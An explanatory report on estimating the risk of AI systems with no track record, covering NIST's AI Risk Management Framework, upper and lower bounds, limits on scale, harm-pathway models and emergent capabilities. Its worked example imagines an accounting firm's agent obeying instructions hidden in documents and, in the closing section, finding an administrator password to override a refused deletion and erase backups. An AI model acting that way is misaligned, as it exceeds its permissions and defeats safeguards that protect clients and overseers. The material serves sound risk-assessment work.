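# Assessing the risk of AI systems with no track record: upper-bound estimates and limits on scale

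## Why a missing track record changes risk assessment

Risk assessment means estimating how probable and how severe a harm would be, so that someone can decide whether to accept, reduce or avoid it. Insurers, engineers and safety regulators base much of this work on records. They divide the number of past accidents by the amount of use and assume that next year will resemble previous years. A track record is evidence from past use of the same system, or of systems similar enough to predict its behaviour. New kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) system often have none. A developer may release a model with abilities that no earlier model had, to people who will use it in ways nobody has tried, so any estimate of the harm has to be based on something other than a track record.

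### Likelihood, magnitude and exposure

An estimate of harm has three parts. Likelihood is the probability that a particular harm occurs, per use or over a given period. Magnitude is how much harm one event does, measured in deaths, money or another unit. Exposure is the number of uses, users or hours over which the harm could occur.

An invented example shows how they combine. An accounting firm uses ordinary software to file and send its clients' documents. Over three years the firm ran 600,000 tasks through the software, which sent a confidential file to the wrong person six times, at a cost of about $50,000 each time. The likelihood is therefore 6 in 600,000, or 1 in 100,000 per task, and the magnitude is $50,000. If the firm plans 200,000 tasks for next year, then

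expected harm = likelihood × magnitude × exposure = 1/100,000 × $50,000 × 200,000 = $100,000,

which is two misdirected files. The firm's plans supplied the exposure. Its past incidents supplied the other two numbers.

Exposure should be assessed separately because an event that is rare on any one task can become likely over many tasks. The chance of a misdirected file is 1 in 100,000 on any single task. Over 200,000 tasks, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000, or about 86%.

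Now suppose the firm replaces the software with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to open files, decide what to do with them and send messages without waiting for approval. The software's record of 600,000 tasks is little help in estimating the agent's risk. The agent may misdirect fewer files than the software did. It may also do things the software could not, such as obeying an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a document, or deleting a client's archive while tidying it. The firm has no record of such harms because it has not yet run any tasks in which they could occur.

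A short record is little better than no record when the harm is rare and severe. If the agent destroys an archive once in a million tasks and each loss costs $20 million, the expected cost is $20 per task, compared with 50 cents per task for misdirected files at the old rate. But the agent has about a 90% chance of completing its first 100,000 tasks without destroying an archive. About nine in ten firms would therefore see no such loss in those tasks and estimate the largest part of their risk at zero. The remaining firms would have lost an archive and would probably overestimate the rate.

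### The NIST framework and its likelihood clause

In the United States, the standard reference for organisations that manage such risks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* gives the release date of version 1.0 as 26 January 2023. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The framework is voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) that insurers or courts may expect developers to show reasonable use of it as part of due care.

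NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The definition has no separate term for exposure, so readers have to supply one whenever a likelihood is stated per use.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three depend on. In Map, an organisation establishes a system's purpose, users and possible effects. In Measure, it tests and tracks the risks identified in Map, and in Manage, it responds to them. NIST does not require a particular order, but it expects most organisations to start with Govern, then do Map, then the other two. After Map, the organisation makes an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

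In Map 5.1, NIST asks organisations to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, "or other data". Past uses and incident reports are forms of track record, and outside feedback mostly is too, since people comment best on what they have seen working. Expected use gives the exposure and some idea of the setting, but no failure rate. For a system without precedents, only "other data" remains. That category can include laboratory tests, expert judgement or a model of how the harm would come about, so Map 5.1 allows everything an assessor would need, but it gives no method for making the estimate, even though the decision to go ahead comes next.

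### What commenters asked NIST to add

NIST drafted the framework in public. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, two drafts in 2022 and three workshops. By NIST's count, more than 240 organisations contributed.

Commenters on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework objected early to relying on the past. In response to NIST's request for information, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned that a framework based on "a static snapshot of AI risks" would miss important new ones. NIST's concept paper included a passage on low-probability, high-consequence effects, but NIST left it out of the first draft. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), a letter from researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, asked NIST to restore the passage, as did *Comments on the Initial Draft of the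 NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022), written on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit.

Daniel Eth, an individual respondent in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), addressed the draft's likelihood clause. He accepted that the rate of past incidents is probably the right guide for most uses, but thought it could understate the harm from emerging technologies with a limited record, especially where a failure is both very unlikely and very severe. He proposed adding that where severe tail risks (rare, extreme outcomes) may occur, organisations may need other methods, such as analyses that put a lower bound on the likelihood.

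Schuett and Anderljung took a different line on the same clause. They wanted NIST to name incident databases, because a well-curated collection gives a more accurate rate than scattered reports in the press or in research papers. That would help with harms that have already happened to somebody. It cannot help with a failure that no system has yet had, and even the pooling of known incidents remains unfinished business. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November 2026, still lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work, after a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that NIST now uses in place of AI.)

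*Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft Paper* (2022), one of the two anonymous submissions on the first draft, covers systems trained with unusually large amounts of computing power and data, whose capabilities "cannot yet be well-estimated". The writer asked for special profiles for these systems, and for detailed guidance where a system will meet too many different conditions for anyone to test every risk beforehand. The submission contains no proposal for upper-bound risk estimates or limits on scale.

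The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation, proposed an upper bound in its comments on the second draft and on the Playbook, NIST's companion volume of suggested actions. The federation thought it reasonable to use track records for most AI systems, but it worried about emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or conduct that appear in particularly advanced models and for which assessors may find no relevant precedent. It suggested that where data are scarce, organisations should aim to provide an "upper bound" on possible negative impacts, for example by "limiting the scale of an AI system's influence" until they can guarantee a low enough level of risk.

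That sentence combines two things that are easier to handle separately. An upper bound on likelihood is a finding about the system, and evidence can raise or lower it. Limiting scale is a decision about exposure, which an organisation can make on the first day, when it knows almost nothing about the system. The word "guaranteed" also promises more than any estimate can provide, since every bound holds only under its assumptions. Still, the federation had seen that someone who cannot yet show that a system rarely fails can at least limit how many chances it has to fail.

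Several commenters also asked when an organisation should stop. The federation wanted a method for making go/no-go decisions where there may be catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *First Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a letter from another non-profit, asked for clear guidance on when to halt development or hold back a system, and warned against offsetting a system's risks with its benefits. It also listed ways in which small risks grow. "Accrued risk" comes from events that are improbable in the short term but build up to a significant probability, as the firm's misdirected files did. "Correlation risk" covers harms that tests of single cases miss because they arise when many users or copies of a system make linked decisions. For example, one bad rule in the agent's address book could misdirect a thousand files in an afternoon, which would make the worst day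 far worse but might not visibly change the yearly average.

### What NIST adopted

Version 1.0 included neither bound. Its likelihood clause added magnitude, benefits and outside feedback to the first draft's wording, but still relied on past use. NIST did pay attention to the letters, though. In a second Berkeley letter, *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) objected that the phrase "deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" might suggest that testing could wait until after release. Version 1.0 uses the phrase "the AI system to be deployed" instead.

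NIST's second draft called for a halt in some cases "where an AI system presents the highest risk". The Berkeley researchers urged NIST to retain the passage, and the final version kept the advice with different wording. It says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently ..." if the level of negative risk is "unacceptable", such as when serious negative effects are about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

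This language is strong for a voluntary document, but it is hard to apply to a system without a record. NIST does not say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present", and it lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear. The final text also replaces the second draft's "mitigated" with "managed". This change may matter, because the responses to risk that NIST listed in that draft included transferring a risk and accepting it. Read literally, the final text would let an organisation resume work without making anything safer.

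NIST has two further provisions for risks that nobody can yet measure. Under Measure 1.1, organisations document what they will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 3.2, they consider ways of tracking risks that current techniques cannot easily assess, or for which no metric exists. This wording comes from myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2*, a third-party copy of NIST's text. Barrett and colleagues had supported an earlier version of Measure 3.2 and suggested a risk register, a running list of identified risks that someone reviews at intervals. Tracking is useful once a system is in use, but it cannot settle whether to switch the system on in the first place.

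Under Measure 2.6, which is more demanding, an organisation demonstrates that the system to be deployed is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Showing that a risk does not exceed some level means putting an upper bound on it. NIST declined to add the term but kept a requirement that is difficult to meet without such a bound when a system has no precedents.

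NIST has not yet replaced the 2023 text. It describes a revised version as in progress, and the only changes it specifies come from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes affects how to estimate likelihood. NIST has also added a profile for generative AI, in July 2024, and a concept note on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. Its topic page on AI, which became NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) with the change of vocabulary, still listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026.

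### Why an assessment needs both bounds

Eth and the federation asked for opposite bounds on the same risk estimate. Under stated assumptions, a lower bound is a value the true risk is unlikely to fall below, and an upper bound is one it is unlikely to exceed. An upper bound also has a stated level of confidence.

A lower bound on risk takes much less work to establish than an upper bound, because one route to the harm is enough. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the documents reaching the accounting firm carries a hidden instruction to send files elsewhere, that each task involves one document, and that in realistic tests the agent obeys at least half of such instructions. Then the agent will misdirect a file at least once in 20,000 tasks on average, and other routes can only raise that rate. An upper bound has to cover every route, including those that nobody at the firm has thought of, so ruling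 out a long list of possible dangers is not enough to establish it.

Suppose also that the firm will accept at most two misdirected files in its 200,000 tasks a year, which is the old rate of 1 in 100,000.

| What the firm has established, per task | Expected misdirected files a year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of 1 in 20,000 | At least 10 | Stop, or remove the cause and assess again |
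| Upper bound of 1 in 1,000,000 | At most 0.2 | Proceed |
| Lower bound of 1 in 1,000,000 | At least 0.2, possibly thousands | Undecided |
| Upper bound of 1 in 1,000 | At most 200, possibly none | Undecided |

People often misinterpret the undecided rows. When a team has looked hard and found only one minor route to harm, the lower bound is low, which may mean that the system is fairly safe but may equally mean that the search missed other routes. A high upper bound does not show that an agent is dangerous, because it can just as easily result from thin evidence. NIST similarly notes that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

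One objection to requiring a low upper bound on risk before use is that it may delay useful, harmless systems for a long time, since honest upper bounds start high when a system is new. Much of the disagreement is about who should carry the burden of proof. Critics carry it if a system may run until someone establishes a high lower bound on its risk, whereas requiring a low upper bound first puts the burden on the developer, as Measure 2.6 does.

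A limit on scale eases the dilemma without removing it. Even with an upper bound no lower than 1 in 1,000, the firm could let the agent do 2,000 tasks a year instead of 200,000 and expect at most two misdirected files. The agent would be no safer per task, but the firm could learn more about it while limiting the damage. The same cap protects the archives much less. If 1 in 1,000 is also the best upper bound on the chance of destroying an archive, 2,000 tasks could destroy two, at a cost of $40 million, and the firm would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete. Barrett and colleagues made the general point in their first letter that adapting as one learns suits large uncertainties but is inadequate on its own against hazards already identified as catastrophic and irreversible.

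Assessors first describe, step by step, how the system could cause harm, and rate how large each harm could be, for which they can use the scale in NIST's older security guidance. They then estimate what the system can do, including abilities nobody predicted, to determine which of these harms are possible. Next, they calculate an upper bound on the likelihood of each harm and raise it to allow for mistakes in their own assessment. Whoever is responsible for the system compares the result with the risk they can accept. If it is too high or still too uncertain, they stop the system or limit its scale, gather evidence from any use they allow, and raise the limit step by step only as the upper bound comes down.

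## Describing how harm could occur and how large it could be

The accounting firm has no record for its agent, but it has records for other ways of doing the same work. An assessor could use these as a reference class, which is the group of past cases used to estimate the risk of a new one. For a familiar system, the reference class is the same system in earlier years. Every reference class available for the agent differs from it in some way that matters, and the choice between them can change the estimate more than any later calculation does.

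### Using several reference classes

When no reference class fits well, an assessor can use several, write down how the new system differs from each, and report the range of estimates they give. Suppose the firm finds three sets of records on misdirected files.

| Reference class | Rate per task | Files a year at 200,000 tasks | How the agent differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's old software | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | It chooses recipients itself, so its rate is probably higher |
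| An AI assistant that drafts messages for staff to approve | 1 in 20,000 | 10 | Nobody approves its messages, so its rate is probably higher |
| Clerks who sent files by hand | 1 in 4,000 | 50 | It does not get tired, but it does not know the clients either |

The rates differ by a factor of 25, from 2 to 50 files a year. An average would hide that disagreement, so the firm should report the whole range, with its reasons for expecting the agent to fall near one end. Two of the comparisons suggest that the agent will do worse than the record, so the firm should give little weight to the bottom of the range. The agent may be worse than all three, so the top of the range is not an upper bound.

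A reference class also includes only the harms its members could cause. Neither the clerks nor the old software would obey an instruction hidden in a document. If the agent does so once in 20,000 tasks, as in the earlier example, that adds ten files a year to either rate.

Records may also count different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, including the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, which the paper treats as a lower bound because it covers only what victims reported. An assessor who used either figure without checking what it counts could get the baseline wrong by a factor of about 30.

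### Breaking a harm pathway into steps

When a harm appears in no reference class, the assessor has to work out how it could occur. A harm pathway is the sequence of steps by which a system's behaviour or use leads to a harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the practice of quantifying such sequences to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers used fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and event trees, which trace what could happen after a first failure.

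The firm's worst case, the loss of a client's archive, might take five steps:

1. The task involves tidying stored files (1 in 10).
2. The agent mistakes a live archive for a redundant copy (1 in 1,000).
3. It deletes the archive without asking anyone (1 in 5).
4. The storage system allows the deletion (1 in 4).
5. The firm cannot restore the archive from a backup (1 in 5).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The likelihood per task is their product:

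1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Over 200,000 tasks, the firm should expect to lose 0.2 archives a year, which at $20 million each comes to $4 million.

Nobody at the firm could have guessed "1 in a million" directly. But the firm can get the first number from its task logs, and could get the last two from trial deletions and restorations. Only the second and third steps depend on how the agent behaves, so the missing track record affects just those two numbers.

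How finely to split a pathway is a matter of judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step. They leave out steps that the harm does not require and steps that would count the same failure twice. They also stop dividing when data exist for a whole step but not for its parts. Finer steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But a detailed breakdown may miss routes that an expert judging the whole step might allow for. Experts who estimate narrow parts may also each have a different mechanism in mind, so that their estimates do not combine into a coherent scenario.

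### The six-step method and a ransomware model

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use it. The method of Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the more detailed proposals. It has six steps:

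1. Choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which the researchers cut down by looking at history, plausibility and where AI was likely to help.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of each step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
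4. Choose indicators, mainly scores on standard tests of AI systems, that give indirect evidence of how much AI would help.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every input from its range of plausible values, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

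Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios and published one model in full. In it, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. These are the inputs without AI, apart from two preparatory steps that the researchers treated as certain to succeed:

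| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
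| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The most likely step probabilities multiply to 6.4%. The ransom figure already allows for the 70% of victims who refuse to pay. The yearly loss is therefore

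10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million.

Some of these inputs are rough. For attempts per group, the researchers made three estimates: 150 from the hours of work an attack takes, 350 from the number of successes that groups achieve, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. They chose 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attacks succeed. With the model's figure of 6.4%, they would be roughly 550 and 625, above the 95th percentile in the table. Because the researchers published their working, a reader can find this problem and recalculate the total, which would not be possible if they had published only a rating of "high".

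One specialist reviewed each of the nine models. To test such reviews, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of incident data. Reviewers may still accept plausible errors because they start from a finished model.

### What the experts estimated

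For the fifth step, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, of whom nine took part. The researchers used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answered alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. The group then discussed the answers, and everyone estimated again. With ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, each expert had 50 judgements to make.

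The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

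Because eliciting estimates from experts is slow, the researchers also had a language model play five experts. For attackers using the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year, with a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th of $1.75 billion. This 200-fold range is probably too narrow, because the human experts expected much larger increases in total loss, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The risk model is more useful for showing which inputs need better evidence, and these results suggest that the quantities should take priority over the probabilities.

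The method is also weaker for new harms than for old ones. Ransomware existed long before capable AI, so the researchers could start from real incidents and estimate only what AI adds. If nobody has yet attempted an attack, the numbers of attackers and attempts both start at zero, and multiplying them by an estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and decided that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. In such a case an assessor can still use the pathway to list what is missing, but should not invent precise numbers to fill the gaps.

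### Rating how large the harm could be

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) suggests rating the magnitude of harm on a five-level scale from NIST's security guidance, Special Publication 800-30. An assessor can use the scale for harm to an organisation, to individuals, or to society as a whole.

| Level | Expected effect | Possible example at the firm |
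|---|---|---|
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | The firm loses many archives and closes |
| High | One severe or catastrophic effect, such as a death, a major financial loss or the loss of a primary function | The firm loses one archive |
| Moderate | A serious effect: the organisation works much less effectively, or people suffer significant but not life-threatening harm | The agent misdirects files for a week |
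| Low | A limited effect | The agent misdirects one file |
| Very low | A negligible effect | A file arrives late |

The scale helps people to sort harms quickly, but its top level is very broad. The closure of one firm and a national disaster can both rate as "very high", depending on whose losses the assessor is considering. Barrett and colleagues therefore added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society:

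- The same weakness could cause failures across critical infrastructure or essential services.
- Small harms could accumulate, or combine with other problems, across a large part of the population. Bias that affects many people in the same way is one example.
- The system could have many high-impact uses or misuses beyond its intended one, as general-purpose models do, or could help to improve AI systems themselves.
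- The system could pursue a badly specified goal, such as a short-term measure that stands in for what its designers wanted.

They also tell assessors not to drop a scenario merely because nobody can yet measure its probability or consequences.

Correlated failures across many firms may not show in an average, as with the bad rule in the agent's address book. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance of losing its archives each year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms lose their archives each year, and practically never more than 30. If a single faulty update would cause all the losses, no firm loses its archives in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 lose them at once in the remaining year. The expected number of losses per year is ten in both cases, but only in the second could the losses overwhelm insurers and recovery services.

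### Bounding magnitude by what the system can reach

An assessor can often put an upper bound on magnitude without knowing how the system will fail, by adding up everything it could affect. For the firm's agent, the calculation might look like this:

- **Accounts.** The agent can open the files of 200 clients. By contract, the firm would owe each client at most $500,000 for a disclosure, or $100 million in all.
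- **Money.** It can make payments of up to $40,000 a day, and staff check the accounts every five working days, so it could misspend $200,000 before anyone noticed.
- **Stored data.** It can delete 12 archives worth $20 million each, or $240 million in all.
- **Equipment and people.** It controls no machinery. For an agent in a warehouse or a water plant, this entry would cover what the machines could damage and how many people they could injure.

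The firm could lose at most about $340 million in total through these routes, but its clients might lose more than their contracts allow them to recover.

Such a bound depends on the system being unable to extend its reach. An agent might find a password in a client's file or persuade an employee to grant it access. In the ransomware model, intruders who have gained administrator rights and found the important systems spread to other machines 65% of the time. That figure is for criminals attacking small companies, but it is a reason to count what the system could reach after one plausible breach of its permissions, as well as what it can reach today. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), nobody controls the model's reach. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by multiplying expected harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for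 public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can copy, retrain or strip of safeguards. Their values are illustrative assumptions.

### Why past averages understate large losses

The firm's six past incidents cost about $50,000 each, but that figure would be a poor estimate of the next one's cost if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Ransom demands seem to follow this pattern. In survey data that Murray and colleagues used, companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million faced a median demand of $330,000 but a mean of $1.7 million, about five times as much.

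Suppose that an incident involving misdirected files costs at least $25,000, and that the probability of a loss greater than x is $25,000/x. Half of all incidents then cost less than $50,000, but one in a hundred costs more than $2.5 million and one in a thousand more than $25 million. There is a 94% chance that none of six incidents costs more than $2.5 million, so the firm cannot rule out such losses from its record.

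With no limit on losses, the mean of this distribution is infinite, and the average loss tends to keep rising as incidents accumulate. With a maximum loss C, the mean is $25,000 × (1 + ln(C/$25,000)). If C is the $100 million that the firm could owe for disclosures, the mean is about $232,000, nearly five times the figure from past incidents. The bound on reach therefore affects the expected loss as well as the worst case, and without it the expected loss may have no meaningful value.

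Murray and colleagues acknowledge in both reports that their method probably understates heavy-tailed risks, because experts give ranges for the average loss and not for the worst individual events. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The firm would then make one estimate for ordinary misdirected files and another for an incident that exposes every client.

### Omitted pathways

A sum over harm pathways includes only those that somebody thought of, so it tends to be too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods assume engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor assumption for language models in open-ended settings. Existing standards provide limited help with listing pathways, because most AI-specific standards address systems with a narrow purpose, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and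 colleagues, 2026). Murray and colleagues favour historically common attacks when selecting scenarios. They argue that novel attacks probably account for little of the risk over the next 12 months, but this argument is weaker over a longer period or for a more unusual system.

One remedy, which Jackson and colleagues describe, is to work forward from a system's capabilities, knowledge and permissions to possible harms, then work back from the harms. Another is to add up the estimated rates for the listed pathways and compare the total with the rate in a reference class. If the firm's listed pathways for misdirected files add up to 1 in 50,000 tasks, but a similar assistant with human approval has a rate of 1 in 20,000, the list is probably incomplete.

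The assessor can also add a "leak" term, the probability that the harm occurs by an unlisted route. Murray and colleagues accept that such a term is normally necessary, but set it to zero for simplicity. If the firm learned that a fifth of incidents with comparable systems had happened by routes nobody had listed, it could divide its total by 0.8. If no similar systems exist, the firm would have to guess the fraction, but its guess would probably be more accurate than assuming zero.

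### Compounded caution

Assessors who are unsure of their estimates often make each one pessimistic, and these adjustments multiply. If the firm doubles all five probabilities in its archive pathway, their product rises by a factor of 32 (2⁵), from 1 in a million tasks to 32 in a million, and the expected loss rises from $4 million to $128 million a year.

Simulating with the whole distributions avoids this. Suppose each best estimate is a median, each doubled value is a 95th percentile, and the errors are independent and lognormal, so an estimate is as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by a factor of two. High errors at some steps tend to offset low ones at others. The 95th percentile of the product of all five steps is 2^√5, or about 4.7, times the best estimate, and only about one draw in 8,500 exceeds 32 times that estimate.

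The ransomware model gives a larger example. Without the extortion step, multiplying the 95th-percentile inputs for attackers with the AI available in October 2025 gives recovery costs of about $32 billion a year. The simulation's 95th percentile for the same costs was $1.4 billion, so multiplying the cautious inputs overstated that figure by a factor of 23.

The smaller number is too low, however, if one mistake affects every estimate, because the errors then do not offset each other. This could happen if tests made the agent look more careful than it is. With perfectly correlated errors, the 95th percentile in the firm's example really is 32 times the best estimate, and with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair it is about 15 times. Murray and colleagues preserve some of this correlation by drawing all the inputs for each simulation run from one expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay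 together. The firm should likewise decide which errors its estimates share, simulate them together, and choose a cautious percentile only once, from the final result.

### Dependent steps

The steps themselves can also depend on one another, even when the assessor knows every probability exactly. Suppose backups fail in 1 in 5 of the firm's routine restorations. If the agent can also delete backups, the failure rate after it has deleted an archive might be 4 in 5, and using the routine rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of four. If staff make a fresh backup before every large tidying job, the failure rate might be 1 in 20, and using the routine rate would overestimate the risk by the same factor.

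When there are alternative routes to the same harm, overlooking a shared cause makes the estimated risk too high rather than too low. If two routes are independent and each succeeds half the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 50%.

The simplest remedy is to ask how often the backup would fail given that this agent has just deleted the archive. When several steps have a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, the assessor can include it as a separate variable in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. When the cause is unknown, a copula can link the variables without changing their individual probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe both methods but keep their own model simpler. For example, they do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success,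 even though easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

If an assessor cannot estimate how the steps in a pathway depend on each other, treating the doubtful steps as certain gives a cautious figure without any assumption about how they are related. If the firm trusts only its first two estimates, the archive pathway can occur at most once in 10,000 tasks. That allows for 20 lost archives a year, more than the 12 the agent can reach, so the figure is too high to be much use. But the firm can let the agent delete some dummy archives and then try to restore them. If one deletion in 20 gets through and cannot be reversed, the maximum rate falls to once in 200,000 tasks, even if the agent never asks before deleting.

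## Estimating capabilities that were not predicted

The probabilities in a harm pathway depend on what the system can do. In the firm's archive pathway, the fourth step has a probability of 1 in 4 because the storage system blocks three deletions out of four. Suppose the agent has an ability that nobody listed. When the storage system refuses a deletion, the agent can search the firm's files for an administrator's password and delete the archive anyway. The fourth step then succeeds almost every time. The password also lets the agent delete backups, so the chance that the firm cannot restore the archive rises to 4 in 5, as in the earlier example. The likelihood per task becomes

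1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1 × 4/5 = 16 in 1,000,000,

which is 16 times the original estimate, or 3.2 archives a year instead of 0.2. The firm made no mistake in its arithmetic, and its trial deletions were accurate for an agent that stops when the storage system refuses.

An unlisted ability can also create a pathway that is missing from the firm's list, such as imitating a partner's writing to get a payment approved. The leak term does little to account for such pathways, because comparable systems could not cause incidents that required an ability they lacked. The assessor therefore needs an upper estimate of the system's capabilities, a level it is unlikely to exceed even with better tools and more effort than the testers used.

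### The dispute over emergent capabilities

An emergent capability is an ability of a larger or newer model that nobody predicted from smaller or earlier ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent from small models but present in large ones. It measures size by parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and by training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain size, and larger models did much better, so testing only the smaller models would have given no warning of the improvement.

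According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in 2023, arguing that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model that gets most of an answer right scores the same as one that gets none of it. When Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct word or part of a word, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size.

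All-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump in scores. For example, if a task has ten independent steps and the model has to get all of them right, its chance of completing the task is its success rate on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model must complete all of them, raising its success rate per step from 50% to 70% adds only about 3 percentage points to its success rate on the whole task, while going from 80% to 95% adds 49. At 60% per step, the model would probably fail all 50 tasks in a test, and the testers might conclude that it lacked the ability.

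Later research supports part of the original claim. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. For instance, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs may then rise gradually with size, although no single run is close to it. A gradual average is of limited use to a risk manager, who has to deal with one particular model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on small models, likewise finds that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

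The two sides also disagree more about terminology than about risk. Even if scoring completely explains a jump, many harms are all-or-nothing. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps needed to open a locked archive has not opened it. If its success rate rises to 95% per step, it gets in most of the time. The clients whose files it exposes are harmed just as much even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

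### When a smooth trend helps

A smooth trend can give a risk manager warning only if somebody measures it in advance and knows which level is dangerous.

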